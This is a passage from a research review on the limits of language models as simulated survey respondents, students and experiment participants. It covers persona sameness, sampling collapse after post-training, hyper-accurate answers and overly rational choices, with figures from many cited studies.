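Typicality bias may not fully explain this. Raising a distribution to a power enlarges whatever was already most common, so it would make Elara the favourite only if base models already preferred that name for short stories. The study did not compare base models with their tuned versions, so it cannot show whether they did. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite another possible cause from Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Imitating a narrow set of examples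 can lead a model to favour a pattern that was never typical of human writing.

Simple instructions did little to solve the problem. Telling models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect, and neither did letting them reason first. Banning each model's 20 most frequent names cut repetition, but the models then overused other names. Gemma 3, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. The share of English-language characters whose names appear in US records also fell, from 52 to 20 per cent.

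A version of Verbalized Sampling worked much better. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and software chose one. This cut repetition by 89 per cent on average. Adding a running count of names used in earlier stories, with a rule against frequent ones, raised the reduction to 95 per cent. The count helps because each request is otherwise independent, so the model has no record of the personas it has already invented.

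### Different people with the same ideas

Simulated people with different names can still give interchangeable answers. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for this by asking each simulated person twice which colour they associated with a word, for 199 words. If people hold distinct ideas of the colour of "obligation", one person's two answers will be closer together than two different people's answers. If everyone shares the same vague idea, one person's answers will differ as much as two people's do. On a scale of perceived colour difference, the gap between the difference across people and the difference within one person averaged 15.8 for human participants, and it was much smaller for every model.

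A second test used similarity judgments, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, to estimate whether a population held more than one concept of each thing. Human participants had more varied concepts of politicians than of animals, but the models generally did not.

Murthy and colleagues compared pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, in which one model had received additional preference training. That training generally reduced diversity in both tests, with exceptions in the Gemma family. On the colour test, the average reduction was only about half a point, compared with a human score of 15.8, so most of the models' shortfall from the human score existed before this step. The study cannot show how much of the shortfall comes from post-training as a whole, because nearly all the comparison models had already gone through instruction tuning and the one base model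 gave too many invalid answers to be useful.

Persona prompts that described each person's race, gender, home town, age and job increased diversity only a little, and less than adding unrelated or scrambled text to the prompt did. These descriptions may leave out whatever makes people's concepts differ.

### Polls of invented voters

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured how a poll changes as a model writes more of each respondent. They began with 1,000 people per US state, described only by age, sex, race and state, in combinations drawn from census data. Language models then added detail to these people in three ways:

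- **Objective traits:** the model chose items such as income, education and occupation from fixed categories.
- **Subjective traits:** the model also filled in open-ended items such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
- **Free description:** the model wrote a portrait of the person with no template.

Li and colleagues used six open models to generate about a million personas and simulate their votes in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The bare census descriptions came closest to the real results. As the models wrote more, the simulated electorate moved to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The problem persisted when one model wrote the personas and another answered for them. A seventh model, Yi-34B Chat, leaned strongly to the right, so the direction of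 the bias depends on the model.

The drift extended beyond elections. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive green car over a cheaper one, to value the liberal arts over science and engineering, and to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the personas' tastes changed but not how far those tastes were from the public's.

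The free descriptions were cheerful. They often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and seldom mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues suggest that this tone skews the answers. The invented political affiliations probably also skew them more directly, because a persona's affiliation largely determines its vote. Argyle and colleagues took affiliations from real respondents. Li and colleagues used only post-trained models, so their study does not show whether base models would invent a more realistic electorate.

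### Life stories written by base models

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, used base models to invent personas. In their method, Anthology, the model receives the question "Tell me about yourself" and continues the text with an answer. They collected about 10,000 life stories this way. One narrator, in their sixties, remembers going to school hungry, breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk, and a mother who could not resist buying roses. Moon and colleagues report that instruction-tuned models gave short, evasive and vague answers to such prompts, but give no figures.

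A random collection of stories does not represent a country, so Anthology matches stories to real survey respondents. The model repeatedly answers demographic questions as each narrator, which gives a probability for each trait. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.8 and over 65 with probability 0.5, the story scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 as a match for a woman over 65. Each respondent gets the story with the highest score. The model then reads that story and the respondent's actual demographic details, and answers the survey.

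The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the simulated answers and those in a Pew Research Center survey on food and biomedical issues. This distance reflects both how many answers would have to change for the two sets to match and how far they would have to move along the response scale. Two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.057.

| Model answering the survey | Short biography | Matched life story |
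|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.254 | 0.227 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.462 | 0.413 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.532 | 0.472 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.454 | 0.416 |

Replacing a large base model with its tuned version hurt the results far more than replacing the life story with a short biography. Model size also mattered, since the small base model did about as badly as the large tuned Llama. Life stories were not always better than short biographies. With the Mixtral base model, the biographies gave more accurate answer distributions than matched life stories on the two other surveys.

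The main improvements Moon and colleagues report are 18 per cent in agreement with human answers and 27 per cent in consistency. These figures correspond to their comparison of matched backstories with randomly assigned ones, so they are evidence for careful matching more than for long backstories. Even with matching, the error was about 50 per cent larger for respondents aged 65 and over than for those under 50.

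*Anamnesis* (2026) turns the method into an open platform. Its base models answer life-history questions from the American Voices Project, an interview study, and the software balances the resulting stories to fit a chosen population.

### Coverage and proportion

Other recent generators try to prevent sameness by spreading personas out. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a system that writes brief persona outlines in sequence, then expands each one separately. It aims to cover the full range of answers that a questionnaire allows. *PersonaFactory* (2026) used models to write about 796,000 profiles. Another model rejected the poor ones, and a filter removed near-duplicates and limited the number of similar people, which left 743,010 personas from 177 countries.

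Such a collection can include every kind of person and still get the proportions wrong. If a third of personas want to keep the bus lanes, a third want to remove them and a third have no opinion, the TVD from a population that splits 60/30/10 is 0.27. Researchers can correct some of this error by weighting personas to match a census, but the US census does not record political affiliation or outlook, so weighting by those traits requires survey data from real people.

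## Simulated respondents who repeat one answer

Researchers usually put each question to the model once per persona and count the replies. This assumes that each reply is an independent draw from the answers that people fitting the persona would give. Tuned models often violate that assumption by giving the same answer on every call, so the counts can misrepresent a population even when the personas match it in every proportion.

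### One call as one draw

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, trace the assumption of independent draws to survey methodology, which treats a person's answer as partly random. Researchers who evaluate simulated respondents have tended to adopt this assumption without stating it.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. When they asked it to give 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, it always gave 1, so it followed the ban but not the equal split. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When they ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52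 per cent.

The model can vary its answers across calls without a record of the other calls. It only has to give A a probability of 0.7, and the software that picks each token supplies the randomness. So the missing record doesn't justify answering A every time, even if A is a sensible reply to any single call.

Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. In one version, GPT-4o had to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. The numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it still always answered A.

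Jang and colleagues also found this repetition with real survey questions. They asked each of five personas 20 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey items, and repeated each question 50 times. Of the 100 persona-question pairs, 57 produced the same answer in all 50 calls, and 80 produced one answer in more than 90 per cent of calls. The personas specified only race, sex, age, education, income and party. People who share those six traits still disagree with one another, even though any one of them might give the same answer 50 times.

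Some newer models collapse less. On the 70/30 task, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer in 77 per cent of calls, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions from the European Social Survey three times as each of 1,000 personas. All three answers matched in 57.9 per cent of cases, though three matching answers are much weaker evidence of collapse than 50. The variation between calls was still only 12 per cent of the variation among real respondents that the personas' 31 traits did not explain.

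### Why a higher temperature does not help

A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each candidate token. The gap between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, so a 70/30 split needs a gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When asked for a 70/30 split, GPT-4o had a gap of 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Without that instruction the gap was 6.5, so the instruction made the output more lopsided.

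Sampling temperature divides every gap by the same number. Reducing a gap of 14.75 to 0.85 requires a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At 2, the gap is still 7.4, and B would appear about once in 1,600 calls. Removing the limit would not help much, because different questions need different temperatures. For a target of 40/30/15/10/5, Jang and colleagues calculate that the temperature would have to be at least 56.

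The gaps on opinion questions are not always this extreme, but raising the temperature also did little to narrow them. On 13 Pew questions, the average TVD between simulated and human answers fell only from 0.479 to 0.463 when the temperature was raised from 1 to 1.5.

### The contribution of post-training

To test whether tuning causes the collapse, Jang and colleagues asked three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their tuned versions to sample from five distributions stated in the prompt. The average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the tuned version for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5.

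The base models were also imperfect samplers, and all three missed both uneven five-way targets by more than 0.20. Tuning did not always increase the error. On the 70/30 target, the tuned Llama's error was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for the base model.

Preference training cannot be the only cause, because Mistral's developers describe the tuned model as the product of supervised training without RLHF. In OLMo-2, an open model whose developer released every stage, the error rose each time:

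| OLMo-2 stage | Average TVD from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures do not show what DPO alone would do to a base model. Further training of other kinds seems harmless. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more non-instruction tokens, had an error of 0.168, below the base model's 0.203.

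The most direct evidence comes from editing the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Jang and colleagues multiplied the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's by a factor α, then added the result to the base model's weights. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 moves the weights 25% further than tuning did, in the same direction. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.291 at 0.5, 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25. With OLMo-2's instruction tuning, it rose similarly, from 0.236 to 0.410.

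This experiment used the same prompt throughout, whereas the paired comparison gave the base models three worked examples and the tuned models a plain chat instruction. With the same prompt, the gap between the base and tuned Qwen2.5 shrank from 0.34 to 0.26, so the difference in prompts explains some of the original gap but not most of it.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found a related effect in pairs of base and tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In one task, a model was given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. The tuned version of Gemma 3 12B was right 40.4 per cent of the time, close to the base model's 42.1 per cent. But its average loss (negative log-likelihood) was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base model, because it gave far too little probability to answers other than its top guess.

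Results on whole surveys are less uniform. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed OLMo-2 through the same stages and found that post-training moved its answers closer to people's answers on the World Values Survey but further from those on OpinionQA and one other survey. Tuning can narrow a model's range of answers and still improve its score on a survey if it also moves the model's most common answer towards the public's.

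### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Models can often describe a distribution even when they cannot sample from it. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for percentages instead of a single answer, its average TVD from the five stated targets fell to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the prompt contained the targets. The more informative test used 100 Pew questions, for which the model had to estimate the public's answers. A single call asking for the distribution had a TVD of 0.22 from the Pew results, compared with 0.46 for a hundred persona calls. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not help. Asking for percentages is essentially Verbalized Sampling, and the two methods scored about the same.

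Asking for a list of 20 answers also reproduced the stated targets, but the lists were not like 20 random draws. The answers came in nearly the same order every time, and lists of coin flips tended to alternate heads and tails. The model can balance each new item against the earlier ones, and when the researchers cut the list to one item, the collapse returned in full.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling and describing in three pairs of base and tuned models, using 59 Pew questions on economic issues. For sampling, the models gave free-text interview answers, which another model sorted into the survey's categories. The table shows the average TVD from the human answers.

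| Model | Sampled, base | Sampled, tuned | Described, base | Described, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B (tuned version 3.1) | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base model was better at sampling in all three pairs, and the tuned model was better at describing in two. The tuned models sampled badly even at a temperature of 1.5. Giving each of the four options 25 per cent would score 0.271. The tuned models' sampled answers scored much worse than this, and the base models' scored about the same, although the base models did better on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on describing, scored 0.142.

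A pollster who needs only overall percentages will therefore usually get better results by asking a tuned model to estimate them than by having it answer as personas. This was true even on the 25 Pew questions where GPT-4o's estimates were worst. Its estimates had a TVD of 0.34 on those questions, compared with 0.49 for its persona answers.

### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need a separate answer from each person, for instance because the simulated people later talk to one another. For these, Jang and colleagues propose *Prompt-Perturbed Argyle*, named after the silicon-sample paper's first author. It still makes one call per persona, but randomly varies the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description. On the 100 Pew questions, this reduced GPT-4o's average TVD by 21 per cent, from 0.46 to 0.36. In a smaller test, changing only spaces,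 punctuation and the opening words reduced TVD by about an eighth as much.

When nearly all the answers are the same, almost any added variety, even pure noise, will reduce the TVD. The researchers therefore checked whether the new variety followed real divisions. On 25 questions, they compared the gap between Democratic and Republican personas with the gap between real Democrats and Republicans. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the gap had the right direction on 19 questions, up from 16. These results are evidence against the variety being pure noise, though an improvement of three questions is small.

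The variety comes from the random order of the options, which now partly determines whether a simulated nurse chooses to keep the bus lanes. The next question has a new random order, so the effect of order on her answer is unrelated to her other opinions.

### Answers that belong to one person

When a model describes the distribution of answers to each question, it does not produce individual respondents, so it does not show which answers occur together. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) gives the example of life satisfaction and happiness, which usually go together. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60 per cent of people are satisfied and 60 per cent are happy. Both figures would be right whether 60 per cent of people were both or only 20 per cent were. A researcher who wants to sort people into types, or to find out whether satisfied people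 spend more, needs to know how each person's answers combine.

Drawing each answer separately from accurate percentages does not reproduce the agreement between a person's answers to related questions. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on single questions from the European Social Survey, and it closely matched the percentage of people giving each answer in new countries. They then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely answers to related questions agree, which normally lies between 0 and 1. The simulated value was off by 0.49 on average. A version that also learned from complete questionnaires was off by 0.03 and was equally accurate on single questions.

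Asking the same persona every question creates the opposite problem. Suchecki and Florès measured how many independent patterns there were in the answers to their 15 survey questions, on a scale from 1, if all the answers moved together, to 15, if they were unrelated. Human answers scored 9.7 and GPT-5-mini's scored 5.3, so a few of a simulated person's answers predict the rest better than a real person's would. They suggest that the model relies on the same few traits, mainly personal values, to answer many different questions.

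### False precision

A survey's margin of error reflects how much the results would vary from one random sample to another. The usual formula uses only the number of answers and their spread, so a researcher can apply it to simulated answers too. For 1,000 answers that split 60/40, it gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But the formula leaves out the model's error about the population, which generating more answers does not reduce. Hou and Wang (2026) therefore argue in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that a confidence interval for a human population also requires some basis for estimating the errors in the generated answers.

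Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of those errors in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They count a model as worth *r* respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of *r* people. On 961 questions from established surveys, 16 models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents each. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, they were worth between 7 and 49. Most of the models described the distribution, so their figures do not include the extra error from collapsed sampling. A sample of 23 real respondents has a standard error of about 10 percentage points on a 60/40 question. Generating a million answers from a simulation of that quality does not make it more accurate on average.

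Collapse also exaggerates differences between groups. If 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans hold a view, a model that always gives each group's most common answer will produce figures of 100 per cent and zero. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, the tuned models made differences between groups about twice their true size, while the base models shrank them to about 70 per cent of it.

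In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo play 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the simulated ratings varied too little.

They then used the ratings to plan an imaginary study of whether partisans had become more hostile to the other party since 2012. The real data showed an increase of 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, and the simulated data showed an increase of 12.5 points with a standard deviation of 16.1. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase, a researcher would need 129 people based on the real data, but only 16 based on the simulated data. A study of 16 real people would have roughly a one in six chance of detecting it.

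Relationships between traits and opinions were also unreliable. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how ratings varied with each trait, such as age or income, holding the others constant. In 48 per cent of cases the simulated estimate differed significantly from the human one, and in 32 per cent of those it had the opposite sign. They used only tuned models, so their study cannot show how much of the mismatch comes from tuning.

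Simulated respondents are still a poor way to plan sample sizes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of 37 models, instead recommends a conventional statistical model of other people's real answers, which costs less and better reproduces the spread and correlations of those answers. The audit does find language models adequate for predicting the direction of an effect in a pilot study.

### Stable replications of wrong results

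Repeating a survey is normally a good check, because a result caused by an unlucky sample is unlikely to appear twice. It is a much weaker check on a simulation, whose main errors can be the same every time. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested this by repeating a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and recruited three human samples online. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a research centre's blog post, summarises their results.

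Stability depended on how the respondents were generated. Results passed the consistency checks between waves 59 per cent of the time when one prompt produced a whole batch, 75 per cent when respondents were built one after another, and 86 per cent when a varied set of personas was created first and then expanded. Human samples passed 87 per cent of the time. The more elaborate methods improved agreement with the human answers only slightly, and average agreement stayed below 50 per cent in nearly every simulated condition.

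Comparing the answers with another model's is not a reliable check either. When the best model in Bang and colleagues' study missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.

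## Simulated people who know too much

When a tuned model keeps giving the same answer to a factual question, that answer is usually correct. Real people are often wrong, and researchers run many simulations to study those mistakes. Aher and colleagues coined the term *hyper-accuracy distortion* for simulated people giving correct answers that the people they represent would rarely know.

### A crowd without errors

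They found the distortion while simulating the "wisdom of crowds". The classic example is Francis Galton's 1907 report on 787 guesses at the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was only 9 pounds off. High and low guesses partly cancel, so the median can be more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

Aher and colleagues took five general-knowledge questions from Moussaïd and colleagues' 2013 study of 52 people and wrote five more, such as how many keys a piano has. They simulated 1,500 participants by combining each of 500 surnames with the titles Mr., Ms. and Mx. The prompt stated that the participant, such as Ms. Huang, could not consult any source and should make her best guess if unsure, then left a space for a whole number.

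They ran the experiment on a series of OpenAI models. The table compares people with participants simulated by davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-003, a later tuned model. Each cell gives the median answer, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets.

| Question | True value | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
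| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminum, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

With text-davinci-003, most simulated participants answered each of the ten questions exactly right. ChatGPT's medians were also all correct, and so were GPT-4's, except that it rounded the speeds of sound and light. The interquartile range was zero every time.

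Such a crowd is useless for studying how real crowds estimate. A researcher might want to know how much closer the median guess gets to the melting point of 660 degrees as more people answer. In the simulation, one participant is typically as accurate as 1,500, so there is no error for extra guesses to reduce. The simulation also hides how badly the real crowd did on this question, where the median guess was 420 degrees too low.

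The base model's participants made mistakes, but not in the same proportions as people. Their answers were more spread out than people's on three of the five questions and less spread out on the other two.

The distortion also appears when models write fiction. Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story in which five-year-old Alice estimates how long a trip to the moon would take. Alice recalls that the moon is 238,900 miles away, divides by a driving speed of 60 miles per hour, and gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

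### Tuning, size and knowledge

Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause, since it rewards models for truthful answers. Consistent with this, later versions of davinci, which had presumably received more post-training, were more uniformly accurate. But OpenAI had not released the details of these models, so they may have differed in other ways, such as their training text. Model size also matters, because a model cannot repeat a fact it never learned. For example, the smallest model's simulated participants gave a median answer of 10 bones.

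Comparing matched base and tuned models of several sizes would separate these explanations. If large base models are also too accurate, knowledge from base training is at least part of the cause. If only the tuned models are too accurate, post-training either taught them new facts or made them state facts they had already learned, even when playing someone who would not know those facts.

Post-training probably does not add the facts that make tuned models too accurate when they simulate people. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model completing text scored 0.116 higher overall than its tuned version answering in a chat, and it did better on every type of fact. The prompts differed as well as the training, so training may not explain the whole gap.

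Preference training can raise accuracy without adding knowledge, as its formula shows. Suppose a base model gives the correct answer, 660, for 30 per cent of simulated participants, and a correct answer earns 1 more unit of reward than a wrong one. With β = 0.25, the tuned model answers 660 for 96 per cent of them.

Base models also simulate people who know too much. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, which otherwise argues strongly for using base models, reports that both base and post-trained models struggle to "unknow" what they have learned. People simulated by base models make fewer errors than real people, although many of the errors they do make are typical human ones. Post-training therefore probably worsens an existing distortion, and switching to a base model would only partly fix it.

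### "Correct answers" to questions of opinion

Models can also give almost the same answer every time to questions that have no right answer. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, reran 14 psychology studies on text-davinci-003, with about 1,000 runs of each. They could not analyse six as planned because at least 99 per cent of runs gave the same answer to a key question. They called this the "correct answer" effect because the model seemed to answer as if one answer were correct.

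In every run, the model chose kissing a favourite film star over receiving $50, while people in an earlier replication split 51/49. It also answered every time that it was wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, an answer given by 83 per cent of people. Adding random demographic descriptions to the trolley question did not change the result.

The name suggests an explanation that does not fit every case. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, three of the nine uniform answers they tested did not persist. The model identified as strongly conservative in 99.6 per cent of runs with the original order, and as strongly liberal in 99.3 per cent with the order reversed. It was nearly always choosing the last option. The study included no base model, so it cannot show whether tuning caused either pattern.

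Later models still have trouble with questions that divide people. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, tuned models' TVD was about 0.1 higher on questions where people's answers were evenly spread than on questions where everyone agreed. GPT-4o's identical survey answers across repeated calls, described in the previous section, are a more recent form of the same effect.

### Pupils who pass every test

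Test developers need to know how hard each question is, and they normally find out by trying it on students. Simulated students would be cheaper, but only if they fail the right questions. A common method, the Rasch model, estimates difficulty from

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If every test-taker answers two questions correctly, the results cannot show which is harder.

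*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a test of 21 models on questions from the SAT, an English reading test and the US medical licensing exam. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4 per cent were answered correctly by more than 90 per cent of the models. Difficulty rankings based on the models' results correlated only weakly with the human rankings, at 0.13 for medicine and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

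Telling models to answer as a weak student typically changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4 to 91.4 per cent, and GPT-4o's score on the medical questions rose from 95.2 to 96.0 per cent. The prompts barely described a weak student and included no examples of such a student's answers. Other prompts have worked better. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025), most models' accuracy in mathematics fell noticeably when they played low performers. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception. It reasoned differently as a low performer than as a high performer, but was right just as often.

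Detailed information about a person may not solve the problem either. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulations of specific people, built from extensive data about them, including their cognitive test results. The simulations still chose answers associated with stronger quantitative intuition more often than the real people did.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) reports the largest comparison with children. The researchers collected 71,789 answers to reading-comprehension questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. For each of the 1,198 pupils in one half of the sample, they prompted a model to answer the same questions in the role of a typical 10- or 11-year-old, with a warning that the student "may not always answer correctly". The pupils got 68.7 per cent right, and the six models tested got between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent.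 Newer and more capable models were further from the pupils. Writing the whole prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference.

### Random errors and realistic errors

It is easy to lower a simulated class's average score without making its mistakes realistic. Balog and Bakken randomly changed about 29 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's correct answers to wrong ones, which brought the average down to that of real pupils. But the simulated pupils were then as likely to get an easy question wrong as a hard one, so a teacher would learn almost nothing from them about what children struggle with.

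Balog and Bakken's own method limits how much of a text the model can use. The model reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. Software then removes the text, and the model answers from those notes alone. In one version, the model reads once and keeps four facts for all the questions. In the other, it searches the text for each question and keeps two facts. Balog and Bakken based these limits on research on human working memory and did not fit them to the pupils' scores.

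The table shows the results for Llama. The second column compares the distribution of individual scores with the pupils', using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The last column shows how closely the ranking of questions by difficulty matches the pupils' ranking.

| Simulation | Error in average score | Divergence in spread of scores | Correlation in question difficulty |
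|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona prompt | 0.279 | 0.679 | 0.18 |
| Told to get 65–70% right | 0.277 | 0.661 | 0.21 |
| Correct answers changed at random | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.07 |
| One reading, four facts | 0.037 | 0.093 | 0.30 |
| Search per question, two facts | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| Random guessing | 0.309 | 0.518 | 0.32 |
| The other half of the real pupils | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.85 |

Limiting the model to four facts made the average and the spread of scores much more realistic. It improved the pattern of errors far less, and neither version reproduced the pupils' pattern better than random guessing did. Guessing probably does this well because guessers, like the pupils, are right more often on true-or-false questions than on questions that require ticking every correct box.

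Of the two models tested, Llama did not follow an explicit instruction to give a lower score, but the same instruction reduced the error in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's average from 0.285 to 0.073.

Keeping four random facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four the model judged most important, so the benefit comes mainly from having less information. Balog and Bakken acknowledge that a capable model still selects the facts and paraphrases them accurately, whereas a child may miss the point of a text or misremember it.

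*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the goal as staying within an *epistemic boundary*, which specifies the concepts and strategies available to a learner at a given moment and the misconceptions behind the learner's errors. Both expert shortcuts and random noise violate it. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will answer 52 − 37 incorrectly with 25 but 52 − 31 correctly with 21.

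In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), every model was much worse at giving a student's particular wrong answer than at solving the problem (66.3 against 92.4 per cent accuracy for one model). A model that is willing to give wrong answers may therefore still not make the mistakes a particular student would.

### Holding a misconception in conversation

Trainee teachers can practise on simulated pupils, and trainee doctors on simulated patients. Part of the exercise is to find out what the pupil or patient has misunderstood, which trainees can't do if the simulated person drops the misunderstanding too soon.

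In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils whose prompts listed what they knew and what they got wrong. They selected conversations in which human reviewers had found at least one departure from this profile, so the study does not measure how common departures are. In the lesson on subtraction, 66.9 per cent of departures involved knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had. Another 12.4 per cent involved inappropriate self-awareness, such as recognising a misconception the pupil was supposed to keep.

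The researchers then repeated the teacher's questions that had caused these lapses. With GPT-5.3-chat, the model behind the original subtraction pupils, a question asked on its own caused another lapse 61.7 per cent of the time. With the earlier conversation included or regenerated, the rate was between 70 and 90 per cent. Testing a simulated pupil with isolated questions can therefore make it look more reliable than it is in a lesson.

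More capable models generally lapsed less often, the opposite of Balog and Bakken's finding. The prompts may explain the difference. Balog and Bakken gave the model little more than an age and a school grade, while Xu and colleagues specified what the pupil knew. Stronger models may be better at following such detailed restrictions. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 lapsed slightly less often on isolated questions but more often in conversation. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), however, found that GPT-4.1-Nano simulated the attitudes and behaviour of ordinary computer users better than the larger GPT-4.1.

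A simulated pupil should also correct a mistake for the right reason. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) had seven tuned models play a student defending a wrong answer, then varied the teacher's feedback. The models abandoned the answer at nearly the same rate whether or not the feedback addressed the misconception behind it. A trainee teacher or AI tutor practising on such pupils would appear to succeed about as often with an irrelevant explanation as with a good one.

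Training on mistakes can help, but a model may learn them too broadly. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to hold one misconception also applied it to problems where it did not belong. Mixing correctly solved problems into the training data reduced this. The models acquired the misconception only when the training examples showed each step of the faulty working, regardless of the number of examples.

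## Simulated participants who are too rational and consistent

People make some mistakes even when they have every relevant fact, and much of psychology and behavioural economics studies these mistakes. Gambles with stated odds are the simplest case. They require no background knowledge, so if a simulated participant handles them better than a person would, the difference is in reasoning rather than knowledge.

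### Choosing between gambles

Suppose a participant can take $5 for certain or a 60 per cent chance of $10. A gamble's *expected value* is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so this one's is $6. A participant who always maximizes expected value takes the gamble, but some people would take the $5. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because safety may be worth a dollar to them. Expected value is still a convenient standard for measuring how calculating a participant is.

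*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applied this standard to 9,831 problems from choices13k, a collection of choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. Tuned models predicted what a participant would choose. The results were similar when the models instead estimated the share of people choosing each gamble or made the choice themselves. The table shows how closely the predictions followed the expected-value rule and people's actual choices, both when the models answered directly and when they first reasoned in writing.

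| Model | Correlation with expected value, direct | With reasoning | Correlation with people, direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
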